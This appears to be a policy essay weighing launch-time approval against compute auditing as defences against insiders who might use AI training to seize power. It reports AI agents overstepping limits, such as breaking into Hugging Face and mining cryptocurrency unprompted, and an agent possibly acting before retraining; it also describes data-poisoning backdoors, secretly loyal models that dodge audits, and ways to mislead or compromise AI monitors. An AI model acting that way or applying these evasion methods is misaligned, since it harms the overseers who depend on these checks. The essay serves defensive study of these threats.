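Having people approve every job would already take a large department if each review lasted 30 minutes, and in 5 minutes a reviewer couldn't read much training data. Approving 4% of jobs is feasible for now, but if agent use rose elevenfold again, the number of approvers needed would grow from 14 to about 157. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on automated AI research, forecasts that each leading developer's effective workforce, made up mostly of AI, will grow to tens of thousands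 and then hundreds of thousands.

People still often step in to help AI agents. OpenAI's agents completed without human help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though part of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate. Such help cannot replace independent approval, because the person who helps a stuck agent wants the task to succeed and may be the insider the company is worried about.

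Coding agents are better at monitoring experiments than at many other tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that notices a failing run at 3 a.m. is of little use if it must wait until morning for permission to try a different setting.

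The practical approach is for people to approve whole projects, each with fixed data, a total number of GPU-hours and an end date, and to let agents launch any runs within those limits. An agent working for the researcher would then need someone else's approval to add her own examples to an approved project.

A second AI could do some of the reading, since what human approvers most lack is time for a thorough review. It could go through thousands of training examples in minutes and might notice that a suspicious number favour one person. It could do this for every job, at any hour, without being intimidated by a manager.

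But an AI approver adds little protection if the insider can influence it. The insider could edit its instructions to tell it what to overlook, or include text in a request to mislead it. If the approver is a copy of the company's newest model and that model already has a secret loyalty, it may approve further training that serves the same person. An older model, or one from another developer, would be more independent but might not understand the newest research as well.

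An AI's approval should not count as one of the two signatures under dual authorization, because the rule relies on a second person who can refuse and is accountable for agreeing. The AI is more useful as a filter that can refuse a job or pass it to a person. It should not be able to approve the most sensitive jobs alone.

### Keeping the cost small enough to last

Defenders of launch-time blocking can reply that it need hardly delay ordinary research. DORA's guidance advises teams to identify risky changes early and examine them more closely, instead of treating all changes equally. A developer could do the same by requiring a person's approval only for jobs that can alter its strongest models. At 200 jobs a day, an average wait of two hours would add up to 400 job-hours of delay, compared with 10,000 if the rule covered all 5,000 jobs.

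This reply works for the total delay, but the delay that remains falls on the newest and strongest models, where it does the most harm to a company racing its competitors. OpenAI's researchers seem to value fast work with such models very highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents, The Rundown AI reports.

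After a scare, companies do accept safeguards that slow their work. In July 2026, after its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and paused some other work for longer. Companies find it harder to keep up a precaution for years when nothing happens and rivals do without it. That September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A rule that bound every developer would remove much of the competitive reason to drop a launch check.

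Under pressure, the two controls would probably weaken in different ways. Researchers complain whenever a launch check delays them, so managers will add exemptions, but each exemption leaves a visible change in the approval rule. Few people would complain if auditors fell behind or started closing cases after a glance. The company could go on believing that someone was reading the ledger, because new entries would still appear in it.

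## Whether the certainty of being caught deters insiders

People respond to the risk they believe they face, so even a thorough audit deters insiders only if they have heard of it. A compute ledger may also keep deterring them for a while after auditors stop reading it. If compute accounting discourages forbidden runs before they start, its slowness matters much less.

The argument that it does so has four premises:

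1. Insiders weigh what they could gain against the punishment they risk.
2. They believe that the audit would probably find a forbidden run.
3. Punishment follows when it does.
4. The risk of punishment outweighs the gain.

All four are plausible for ordinary misuse of a company's chips. A researcher who mines cryptocurrency over a weekend might make a few thousand dollars and lose their career. A bid for political power is different, mainly because success could put the insider beyond punishment.

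### Why weak locks are usually enough

Lampson (2009), a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued that everyday security depends mainly on deterrence. A front-door lock will not stop a determined burglar, but the chance of jail, though small, makes burglary a poor way to earn a living. He wanted computers to work similarly, accepting risky requests only from people whom the computer's owner can hold accountable, and keeping good audit records. Such a system can allow a great deal, because the owner can punish misbehaviour or undo it afterwards.

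That roughly describes compute accounting. An AI developer is also better placed to use it than most of the computer owners Lampson had in mind, because attackers on the internet are hard to find, whereas a developer knows its employees' names and pays their salaries.

The economist Gary Becker had already put the offender's choice into a formula. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. The expected utility of the offence is

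EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in the same units as the gain, and U the value the person puts on each outcome. For someone who is indifferent to risk, the offence is worth Y − pf. With a gain of 10 and a punishment of 30, that person gains from the offence only if the probability of conviction is below one third. If conviction is certain, the offence is worth 10 − 30 = −20.

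Becker noted that a government interested only in deterrence could raise the probability of conviction, p, close to 1, set the punishment, f, above the offender's gain, and reduce offences "almost at will". He did not recommend this, because police, courts and prisons cost money, and at some point more deterrence is not worth the expense. Cost is a weak objection when the offence is the takeover of a state, but the approach assumes that someone can still punish the offender afterwards.

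### Watching more closely or punishing harder

Research on crime suggests that a company would do better to watch insiders more closely than to punish them harder. Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) reports that studies of changes in police presence consistently find deterrent effects, but that lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of another of Nagin's reviews, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

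Judges had long believed something similar, and Becker drew the odd conclusion that, if they were right, offenders must like gambling. Suppose an offender faces a 10% chance of a penalty of 50. Doubling either the chance or the penalty raises the expected loss from 5 to 10, but doubling the penalty makes the offence more of a gamble. In his model, only offenders who like gambling would be deterred less by the doubled penalty than by the doubled chance. Insiders like that would worry a company, since they would value a long shot at power above its average return.

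A simpler explanation is that being caught has bad consequences, such as the contempt of colleagues, whatever the official penalty. Those consequences could be severe in AI research, where many people at competing companies know one another.

### Experiments with staff and officials

Evidence from workplaces is closer to the insider's situation than evidence from policing. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied a large academic medical centre whose software flagged 444 employees for opening patients' records without authority. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violated privacy. It did not contact the other 225.

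During the seven-month trial, 4 of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The centre disciplined nobody until the trial had ended. The same software monitored both groups, so the difference came from the email. An AI developer that keeps its audit secret from staff would probably lose much of the deterrence.

The trial covered only people who had already broken the rule once, so it cannot show how many others the monitoring had deterred. Of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as before. Some of these employees may have been following the case of a relative or colleague without realising that the rules forbade it, and may have needed only a reminder. But an insider who secretly alters a model already knows that doing so is forbidden. Jiang and colleagues label the trial nonrandomized, although they describe choosing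 the warned employees at random. One of the researchers worked for Protenus, which sells such monitoring software.

*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed 303 employees at a Taiwanese medical centre and found that the certainty and severity of sanctions both predicted whether employees intended to follow the rules. Intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, because people give up nothing by stating them.

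*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in Indonesia, where the people under audit had money to lose. Each of 608 villages was about to build a road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. In 283 randomly selected villages, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would definitely examine the project. In the rest, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them and surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what each road had cost.

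In villages where an audit was certain, 19.2% of reported spending on the roads was missing, compared with 27.7% in villages where it was not. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards, which suggests that the threat of an audit, rather than corrections by the auditors, reduced the missing spending. This is good evidence that a check after the event can prevent some misconduct, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

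Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money still disappeared. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which could not support a prosecution. The threat of an audit worked best on village heads who had to stand for re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Olken estimated that missing spending in their villages fell to about 6%.

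Some of the corruption also changed form. In audited villages, relatives of local officials became eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, something the auditors did not examine. An insider who expects auditors to compare GPU-hours with approvals might similarly try harder to get a vague approval.

People also differ in how they respond to monitoring. In 2002 Daniel Nagin and three colleagues published an experiment that varied how closely a company monitored its call-centre staff. Many employees cheated more when monitoring eased, as Becker's model predicts, but a substantial share did not. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* reports that staff with below-median attitudes towards their employer logged 79% more bad calls. The researchers thought that conscience guided some employees, whose sympathy for the employer determined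 whether they would consider cheating at all. Staff loyalty is therefore a protection too, and an audit that staff resent could weaken it.

Hospital staff who looked at records and village officials who padded a road budget had far less at stake than someone trying to take over a state. The experiments also measured average behaviour. An audit might deter 95% of the people tempted to misuse a model, but the remaining 5% would probably include the most ambitious and least afraid.

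### When success removes the punishment

Suppose an audit is certain to find the researcher's forbidden run, but 80% of the time it does so only after the point of no return. By then she has power and nobody can punish her. In the other 20% of cases, the company stops her in time, and she loses the gain and suffers the penalty. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the attempt is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2

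An ordinary offence with the same gain, penalty and certainty of detection was worth −20, because a court can still imprison a thief whom the police catch a year late. The speed of detection may matter less than its certainty for ordinary crime, but in a power grab it can determine whether anyone is punished at all.

In general, if d is the chance that the company catches the insider in time, the attempt is worth (1 − d)Y − df. The threat deters an insider who reasons this way only if

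d > Y / (Y + f)

With the penalty fixed at 30, the necessary chance rises quickly as the gain grows:

| Gain to the insider | Chance of timely detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

Harsher penalties lower these figures only up to a point, because a court cannot impose much worse than life in prison and there is no obvious limit to how much a person might value ruling a state.

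The calculation assumes that the insider succeeds whenever the company is late, which overstates her chances. Taking over a state is difficult, and her attempt might well fail for reasons unrelated to the audit, leaving her to face punishment. With the same audit and a gain of 10, the attempt is worthwhile only if she expects at least a 94% chance of success when the company is late. That would deter almost anyone with a realistic view of the odds. With a gain of 1,000, a 4% chance is enough. Fear of failure does little to restrain someone who wants power above everything else, and such a person may also overestimate the odds.

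Lampson argued in *Computer Security in the Real World* that catching and punishing attackers generally matters more than preventing attacks. He made an exception of this kind for national security, where avoiding mistakes matters more because the stakes are much higher and "there are no police or courts available to ...". A foreign intelligence service is already out of reach of the police. An insider would be out of reach after succeeding, and a chief executive who controls the company's discipline may be partly out of reach beforehand.

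### Offenders who cannot pay

Economists have studied a similar problem in accident law. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) asks when a society should make people pay for harm they have caused and when it should make them follow safety rules in advance. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

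At an AI developer, the first factor favours punishment afterwards, because a researcher knows more about her own experiment than anyone who might approve it. But she might be unable to pay and might never face trial, which favours rules in advance. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call these the "judgment proof" problem and the "disappearing defendant" problem. Both would arise if an insider seized control of a state.

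Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out how far such problems weaken the threat of a lawsuit. A person spends x on precautions, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. If q is the chance of a lawsuit after an accident and a is everything the person owns, the person chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, a)

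Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of harm, the person responsible owns $1 million, and half of such accidents lead to a lawsuit. The person then expects an accident to lose them $500,000, which is 1/2,000 of the harm, and so takes far too little care.

In the model, if q or a is low enough, safety rules alone work best and liability adds nothing. If the threat of a lawsuit still deters people enough, using both is best, and the rules can be less strict than they would have to be on their own. A launch check resembles a safety rule, while an audit backed by punishment resembles liability. The comparison is imperfect because the model covers careless people who pay damages, whereas prison can deter even someone who owns nothing. But prison also depends on a court that can still convict. The model therefore supports relying on a launch check against the most dangerous insiders and relying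 more on the threat of punishment against ordinary misuse.

### Accomplices and early steps

Deterrence may still work on the people whose help an insider needs. Suppose an accomplice would gain 2 from the plot but faces the same penalty of 30. With a 20% chance of timely detection, joining is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 30 = −4.4, although the attempt is still worth +2 to the leader. Any chance above about 6% would deter the accomplice. Accomplices also have to trust the leader to reward them after taking power, when the leader may no longer need them.

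A company can add to their doubts by promising lenient treatment to the first person who reports a plot, because each accomplice then has to worry that another will report it first. The plot's leader must not control the reporting channel, though. In the Indonesian villages, Olken also tested anonymous comment forms about the road projects. The forms reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out without village officials' involvement.

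AI makes this less reassuring, because one person with capable AI agents may need few accomplices or none. The researcher could run her weekend job alone. Anyone who helped her thinking it was a routine experiment would not be afraid of punishment.

The company can also punish early preparation, while it still has the power. A plot will probably need several runs, including tests and failed attempts. If the company has a 10% chance of catching each run in time, independent of the others, it has a 27% chance of catching at least one of three, which is just enough to deter the insider with a gain of 10. But the chances may not be independent, since an excuse that satisfied one reviewer may satisfy the next.

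The punishment for an early step is also likely to be lighter. The researcher might lose her job over an unapproved run, but a court probably wouldn't imprison her without proof of her intent. The Indonesian auditors had a similar problem when they found missing receipts but could not prove theft. If dismissal counts as a penalty of 5 instead of 30, the company needs a 67% chance of catching her in time to deter her. A company could announce in advance that it will dismiss anyone who knowingly trains one of its strongest models without approval, whatever the reason. It would then not need to prove a plot, but it would sometimes punish people who meant no harm.

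### Inspecting at random

An audit does not have to examine every job in order to deter. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector decides whether to look and another person decides whether to break a rule, each without knowing the other's choice. In a simple version, an inspection always exposes a forbidden run in time:

| | Insider starts a forbidden run | Insider does not |
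|---|---|---|
| Company inspects | Insider loses 30; company pays for the inspection | Company pays for the inspection |
| Company does not inspect | Insider gains 10; company suffers the harm | Neither gains nor loses |

The only stable outcome is for the company to choose at random whether to inspect and for the insider to choose at random whether to start a run. If the company never inspects, the insider will start a run. If she is sure to start one, the company will inspect, and then she would do better not to start it. But if she is sure not to, the company can save the cost of inspecting.

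The company inspects at the rate r that makes the two choices equally attractive to the insider. This requires 10(1 − r) = 30r, so r is 25%. The insider breaks the rule with the probability v that makes the company indifferent between paying c for an inspection and risking the harm H, so v = c/H. If an inspection costs $50 and the harm would be $1 billion, v is one in 20 million.

A harsher penalty leaves v unchanged. The company inspects less often, because it can do so and still leave the insider indifferent between breaking the rules and following them.

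The company does better if it commits to inspecting slightly more than 25% of jobs and announces this to everyone. The insider's best choice is then to obey. Suppose 200 jobs a day can alter a top model and inspecting each one costs $50 in reviewer time. Inspecting them all would cost $10,000 a day, and inspecting 26% would cost $2,600. The commitment is hard to keep because every inspection looks wasteful once everyone obeys. A program could pick the jobs at random, and someone outside the research group could confirm that reviewers had examined them.

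These savings mostly disappear if the insider has a great deal to gain. With a gain of 100, the company has to inspect 77% of the jobs, and with a gain of 1,000 it has to inspect 97%, which is almost as much work as reviewing them all. If reviewers recognise only half of the forbidden runs they inspect, the inspection rate needed for a gain of 10 doubles to 50%, and for a gain of 100 even inspecting every job would not deter the insider.

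Random inspection is much more promising against accomplices. If reviewers caught every forbidden run they inspected, inspecting slightly more than one job in 16 would deter an accomplice who has 2 to gain and 30 to lose. If they missed half of those runs, the company would have to inspect slightly more than one job in eight.

### AI agents acting alone

When an AI agent starts a forbidden job on a person's instructions, the company can still deter the person if its records show who gave the instructions. It is harder to deter an agent that acts without instructions, as Alibaba's ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency.

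A company cannot fine or imprison an AI agent. It can shut the agent down, delete the model or retrain it, but these threats can deter only a system that cares what happens to it afterwards. An agent that did care might have a reason to act quickly, before the company could retrain it. Many copies of the same model may also be running at once, and shutting down one does not harm the others. A copy that does not remember earlier tasks cannot learn from punishment as an employee can, unless the company describes the punishment in the copy's instructions or training data.

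Retraining can still correct an agent's behaviour, but this is not deterrence, because it alters the model and does not depend on the model's fear of being caught. If the company penalises only the forbidden runs it detects, retraining may also teach the model to avoid detection rather than to stop launching forbidden runs.

The threat of punishment still works on the people who supervise agents. Shavell's model fits them better than it fits a plotter, because their likely fault is carelessness. A researcher who has to answer for every job her agents launch has a reason to restrict what they can do. But the harm from one job could far exceed any penalty the company could impose on her, so she would still have too little reason to take care. The company would have to set some of the limits itself and enforce them before the job starts.

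## Which insider power grabs each control can stop

A limit that a company enforces before a job starts can stop an insider's power grab only if it requires a job that breaks the limit. Some power grabs do, but others use only approved jobs or don't use the company's computers at all.

Suppose the company has a good version of each control. Its launch check blocks any job that would alter one of its strongest models, or use more than 2,000 GPU-hours, unless someone other than the person launching it has approved the exact code, data and starting model. For the audit, a program checks every hour for unapproved jobs, and people examine the files, data and results of approved jobs over the following weeks.

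### Removing a model's guardrails

A lone researcher wants her company's best model to help her with hacking or political manipulation. The model refuses, so she tries to fine-tune a copy until it complies.

The launch check rejects the insider's job because it has no approval to train a top model, regardless of what her examples would have taught the model. The hourly program may detect a short run only after it has finished and she has questioned the model, and locking the weights at that point doesn't take back the answers she got.

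How much that matters depends on how much help she needs. She might get one piece of attack software in an evening, but planning the takeover of a state would probably take weeks of conversations, and the company would cut her off near the start. Forethought similarly says in its report on AI-enabled coups that reviewing logs afterwards helps significantly only against someone who needs many harmful answers.

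Forethought also admits that it has no good answer to fine-tuning. Technical staff often fine-tune models in their research, and any fine-tuning process could produce a model that acts against its rules. Forethought calls for more work on defences and tentatively suggests logging and monitoring all fine-tuning, or automatically testing every resulting model, though it warns that the fine-tuning might train the model to pass the test. It would restrict existing guardrail-free models to interfaces that log their use, or require several people's permission to use them. A company could also train such models only for particular evaluations and delete them afterwards.

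If any fine-tuning can loosen a model's guardrails, some approved runs will loosen them by accident, and an approver who reads the training data beforehand may not foresee it. A launch check therefore reduces the number of guardrail-free models inside a company but cannot eliminate them.

The researcher may not need to train anything, either. Two researchers at the think tank GovAI warn that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies. Those safeguards are outside the model, so the model itself may still have refused some requests. But a launch check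 on training does not stop someone who can already use a version with fewer safeguards.

### Training a large model in secret

A small team might prefer to build a model from scratch, so that it never has guardrails and no colleague ever tests it. The launch check would block an unapproved request for thousands of chips, so the team would have to get approval by lying about the model's purpose, which the check cannot verify.

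Auditors have plenty of time, because a run of this kind takes weeks or months. Matching each job to its approval would catch a slow run that company-wide totals could miss. If the team has approval, the auditors have to judge whether the project is what it claims to be. An unreleased model is not suspicious in itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, count training models that companies never release among the ordinary costs of AI research. The auditors would learn more by asking who wanted the model and who has seen its results, because many people should be able to answer if a project of that size is genuine.

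The team might instead record its chips as serving customers. Kimpson and colleagues designed their power detector for this kind of false declaration. It needs only two power readings a second, and it detected seven of the eight disguises they simulated. The company can also make a simpler check, because chips that really serve customers leave records of requests and bills.

Auditing works better against this plan than against any of the others, because the run is large and slow and every member of the team is a potential witness.

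### Corrupting the data of an approved run

An insider can also change what a model learns by adding examples to the data for a legitimate training run, which is called data poisoning. The launch control would allow the run because the company has approved it, and a later audit would find no discrepancy because the GPU-hours match the ledger.

The launch check catches changes that an insider makes to the training data after approval, but the approver has to spot any made earlier. Auditors have more time to look and can see who edited each file, but colleagues may be using the model before the audit is finished.

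A simple attack needs very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each model's training text to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, a hidden response called a backdoor. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, so a reviewer who read a hundred documents at random would almost certainly have seen none of them.

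The same pattern held in fine-tuning, with a more dangerous backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An insider could therefore use someone else's approved run to create a model whose guardrails she can switch off.

Each backdoor ties a fixed signal to a narrow kind of behaviour, so neither is a secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise many situations in which it could help its beneficiary, choose what to do and hide the reason. Souly and colleagues explored only a narrow set of behaviours and say they do not know whether more complex ones need more data. They also did not test whether backdoors added during pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In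 a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, came closer to a real loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, to favour one politician. The model encouraged extreme action when a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that should have triggered it.

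This narrow loyalty only affected what the model said to certain users, but it took about 60,000 training conversations, including many that taught the model when not to act. A backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 examples in the same set-up. The larger amount of data should make the loyalty training easier to find.

Lamerton and Roger tested this by having another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rate how concerning they were:

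| Poisoned share of the training set | Conversations with the highest rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are small. A sample of 100 from the first set should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably missed more than half of them. But finding a single one is enough to start an investigation. A company could also have the monitor read everything instead of a sample, both before and after launch.

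A more skilled insider might write examples that look harmless. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from tampering, describes an experiment in which an AI judge could not filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet fine-tuning data less carefully than text from the public internet, although insiders can reach it more easily. Their remedies include storage that nobody can overwrite, approval by several people for every change to a dataset, and a log of each change. Forethought would divide the work so that no one team writes the model's rules, turns them into training data and trains the model. These measures all control data, and a company could have excellent compute controls without any of them.

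### Looking for a loyalty in the finished model

Auditors can also test the trained model, but questioning models has worked badly so far. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of getting a model to reveal its loyalty to a politician, including asking directly and writing the start of the model's answer. None worked unless the auditors already knew which politician the model favoured, even when they knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the politician, the best method worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and most methods did much worse. An automated auditing agent could not reliably tell loyal models from unaltered ones without being told both the politician and the kind of user, and it sometimes failed even then.

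The developer's own auditors would start with an advantage because they can read the training data and examine the weights. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment in which teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only talk to the model did not.

They may also be able to guess who would benefit. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages, and a short list of suspects would be a valuable addition to these. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary under each possible condition, but say that the number of combinations quickly becomes too large for this to be practical. For a company worried mainly about its own insiders, the number may be manageable. Thirty suspects and 100 conditions make 3,000 combinations, which would take 60,000 conversations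 at 20 each. A developer whose agents produce millions of transcripts a week could run that many.

Thinking of the right condition is harder. Auditors also need a baseline for comparison, because one small unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations when the auditing agent knew both the politician and the condition. In a separate test of a trained model, the behaviour appeared in 18% of attempts with the right politician's name and in 4% to 8% with four other names.

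Researchers have so far built only narrow loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a broader kind, in which the model constantly looks for chances to help its beneficiary and uses its own judgement about how. It is not yet known whether anyone can build one with current methods, or whether the same tests would find it. A broad loyalty would show in more situations, but a capable model might recognise a test and behave well during it.

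### An executive approves or orders the run

If an executive wants the loyal model, the training run may have a valid approval and so pass the launch check. It would then pass the audit too, because the job matches its approval. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that consequential decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a costly pre-training run, still rest with people like chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees.

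Banerjee and Aarne argue that senior insiders are harder to restrain because they often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would examine it. They cite the frauds at Theranos and Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. None of these cases involved AI, but they show that leaders can mislead outsiders for years, even at companies with many employees.

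Banerjee and Aarne treat junior staff as a possible threat. Researchers and engineers who train models have direct access to the data and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's. An executive with little technical skill would need help from one of them to alter a model.

The executive could also use AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive directs an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal without any human knowing. Some of the conditions for this already exist. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and calculate that people there review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity. They expect companies to start letting agents authorise major runs. An executive who controlled those agents could then both request and approve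 a run.

Both controls therefore need a second approver or reviewer whom the executive cannot fire. Otherwise, they show only that the executive followed the procedure.

### The people who run the cluster take part

The staff who maintain the launch check can change its rules, and the staff who operate the machines may be able to start a job without going through it. The audit then depends on a record that neither group can edit.

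*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies add up the computation each customer receives, using their own records of which machines they allocated, what they billed and how much the customer used. This would give a more detailed account than a cloud company's bill. The proposal is meant to help enforce US export rules, but a developer could ask for the same figures to check on its own staff.

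The cloud company's records may not show which employee or project used a machine, because the company treats the whole developer as one customer. If the developer pays a fixed price for reserved chips, the bill is also the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so only the usage figures would show that machines listed as idle had been working.

These insiders might also swap an approved model for one they had altered. Banerjee and Aarne consider fingerprints of the weights the most promising defence, and Forethought proposes storing copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If even one copy is out of the insiders' reach, a later check can show whether the file has changed. The check cannot show whether the original model was trustworthy, and it does not work during training, when the weights change constantly.

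Any AI monitor that the company trains on the same cluster needs similar protection. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone with access to the training process could compromise the monitor, and suggests that defenders may need a monitor from an independent source.

Splitting these jobs among different people forces an insider to recruit accomplices, but Forethought concedes that two people could still conspire, with one writing the code for a secret loyalty and the other approving it.

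### Running many copies of an existing model

An insider with a large allocation of chips could run thousands of copies of a model the company already has and use them to plan a political campaign, look for weaknesses in government computers or draft propaganda. Because this involves no training, a rule requiring approval for training runs would not apply.

A broader launch check could limit how many chips each person or project uses to run models. That would cap the size of the effort without revealing its purpose. Physical sensors would not reveal the purpose either. Gargiulo and Kulp could tell from a chip's power use that it was running a model instead of training one, but a chip would be running a model whether it was helping a customer plan a holiday or helping an insider plot against the state.

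Totals are not much help either. If a developer has 30,000 agents at work, another 1,000 would add about 3%, which is well within the error that Dean and Larsen expect in an audited disclosure. To find the extra 1,000, an auditor has to know who started the agents and read at least some of the records of what they did.

Auditing has an advantage over blocking in this case, though. Forethought notes that some misuse closely resembles legal work such as lobbying, and that the pattern may become visible only over many sessions. At launch there is just one request to judge, but an auditor can look back over a month and ask why an infrastructure team has been running a thousand agents on election law.

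The audit may well catch a political plan in time, because such plans tend to unfold over months. It would probably come too late to stop a single cyberattack, which could do its damage in hours. Forethought wants companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. If the user is an executive, those outsiders may be the only people who see this information and are free to object.

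### Taking the weights elsewhere

Neither control can stop an insider who copies the weights and trains the model on somebody else's machines. The forbidden job never runs on the company's cluster, so the launch check can't block it and auditors would find an accurate compute ledger.

The company's only chance to stop an insider who copies model weights is to notice the copying. A launch check could refuse an unapproved job that reads the weights, and a reviewer might find an unexplained entry in the storage log. Someone whose normal work involves moving weights would be harder to catch.

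The owner of the other machines might have a record of the run. If the owner is a cloud company, the totals of each customer's compute use proposed for export rules could expose a large training run, even if the customer never used many chips at once. A fine-tuning run is too small to stand out in these totals, and an insider with private machines would have no cloud company to report on them.

A guardrail-free model is useful to its owner wherever it runs, but a secretly loyal model is far more useful inside institutions that trust it. The insider may therefore need to bring it back and pass it off as the company's own. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise every deployment and that someone independently confirm that the deployed model matches the approved one. That second check could catch the altered model when the insider brings it back, wherever it was trained.

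### Do the controls miss the likeliest offenders?

Both controls work best against a junior researcher acting alone, but such a researcher is among the people least able to take over a state. Forethought considers insiders the most significant threat to model security, "especially senior executives". *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists an AI company executive among the people a secretly loyal model might serve. A critic could fairly object that the company would burden hundreds of honest researchers with a control its chief executive can switch off.

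The best reply is that an executive needs other people to switch off a launch check. To get a forbidden run past it, the executive has to persuade an approver, use the emergency override or order an engineer to change the rule. Each of these creates a witness or a record. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, explained in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP that witnesses matter because leaders who try to seize power today need justifications that their helpers will accept. An approval rule would keep at least one person involved even if AI replaced the other helpers.

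Suppose each person who learns of an improper order has a 10% chance of reporting it, and each decides independently. The chance that someone reports it is 10% with one witness, 41% with five, and 65% with ten.

Employees who witness an unusual training run may not decide independently whether to report it. Davidson described a tactic from military coups in which the plotters gather the senior officers and announce that everyone present supports the coup. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence as agreement. An executive who announces the run at a meeting could benefit from the same effect, and ten witnesses might then provide little more protection than one. Employees would decide more independently if they could report privately to someone outside the executive's control.

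Forethought also replies that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would take an easy chance but would not work for years to create one. A leader might not even consider seizing power until getting advice from an unrestricted model that it would serve the leader's goals. If so, a control that a determined executive could remove might still prevent many attempts. Nobody knows how many of the people who might seize power are opportunists.

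Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. It thinks this is harder when other powerful people would be worse off as a result, or when the safeguard is so little burden that removing it is hard to justify. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that, by default, developers trust nobody with access to the training process, including executives.

The reply therefore supports using the controls against executives only if the approvers and reviewers are independent of the chief executive, an arrangement most companies would find uncomfortable. The reply also becomes weaker as AI agents take over the work, because an executive may then need to persuade only the one person who has to sign off.

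### The seven verdicts

These verdicts are based on experiments on models and chips, and on inference from what each control can observe. None is based on a trial of either control against an insider at an AI developer.

| Plan | Launch-time blocking | Compute accounting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A lone researcher removes guardrails by brief fine-tuning | Stops an unapproved run | Finds the run, perhaps after she has used the model | Inference, with evidence that fine-tuning can take under an hour |
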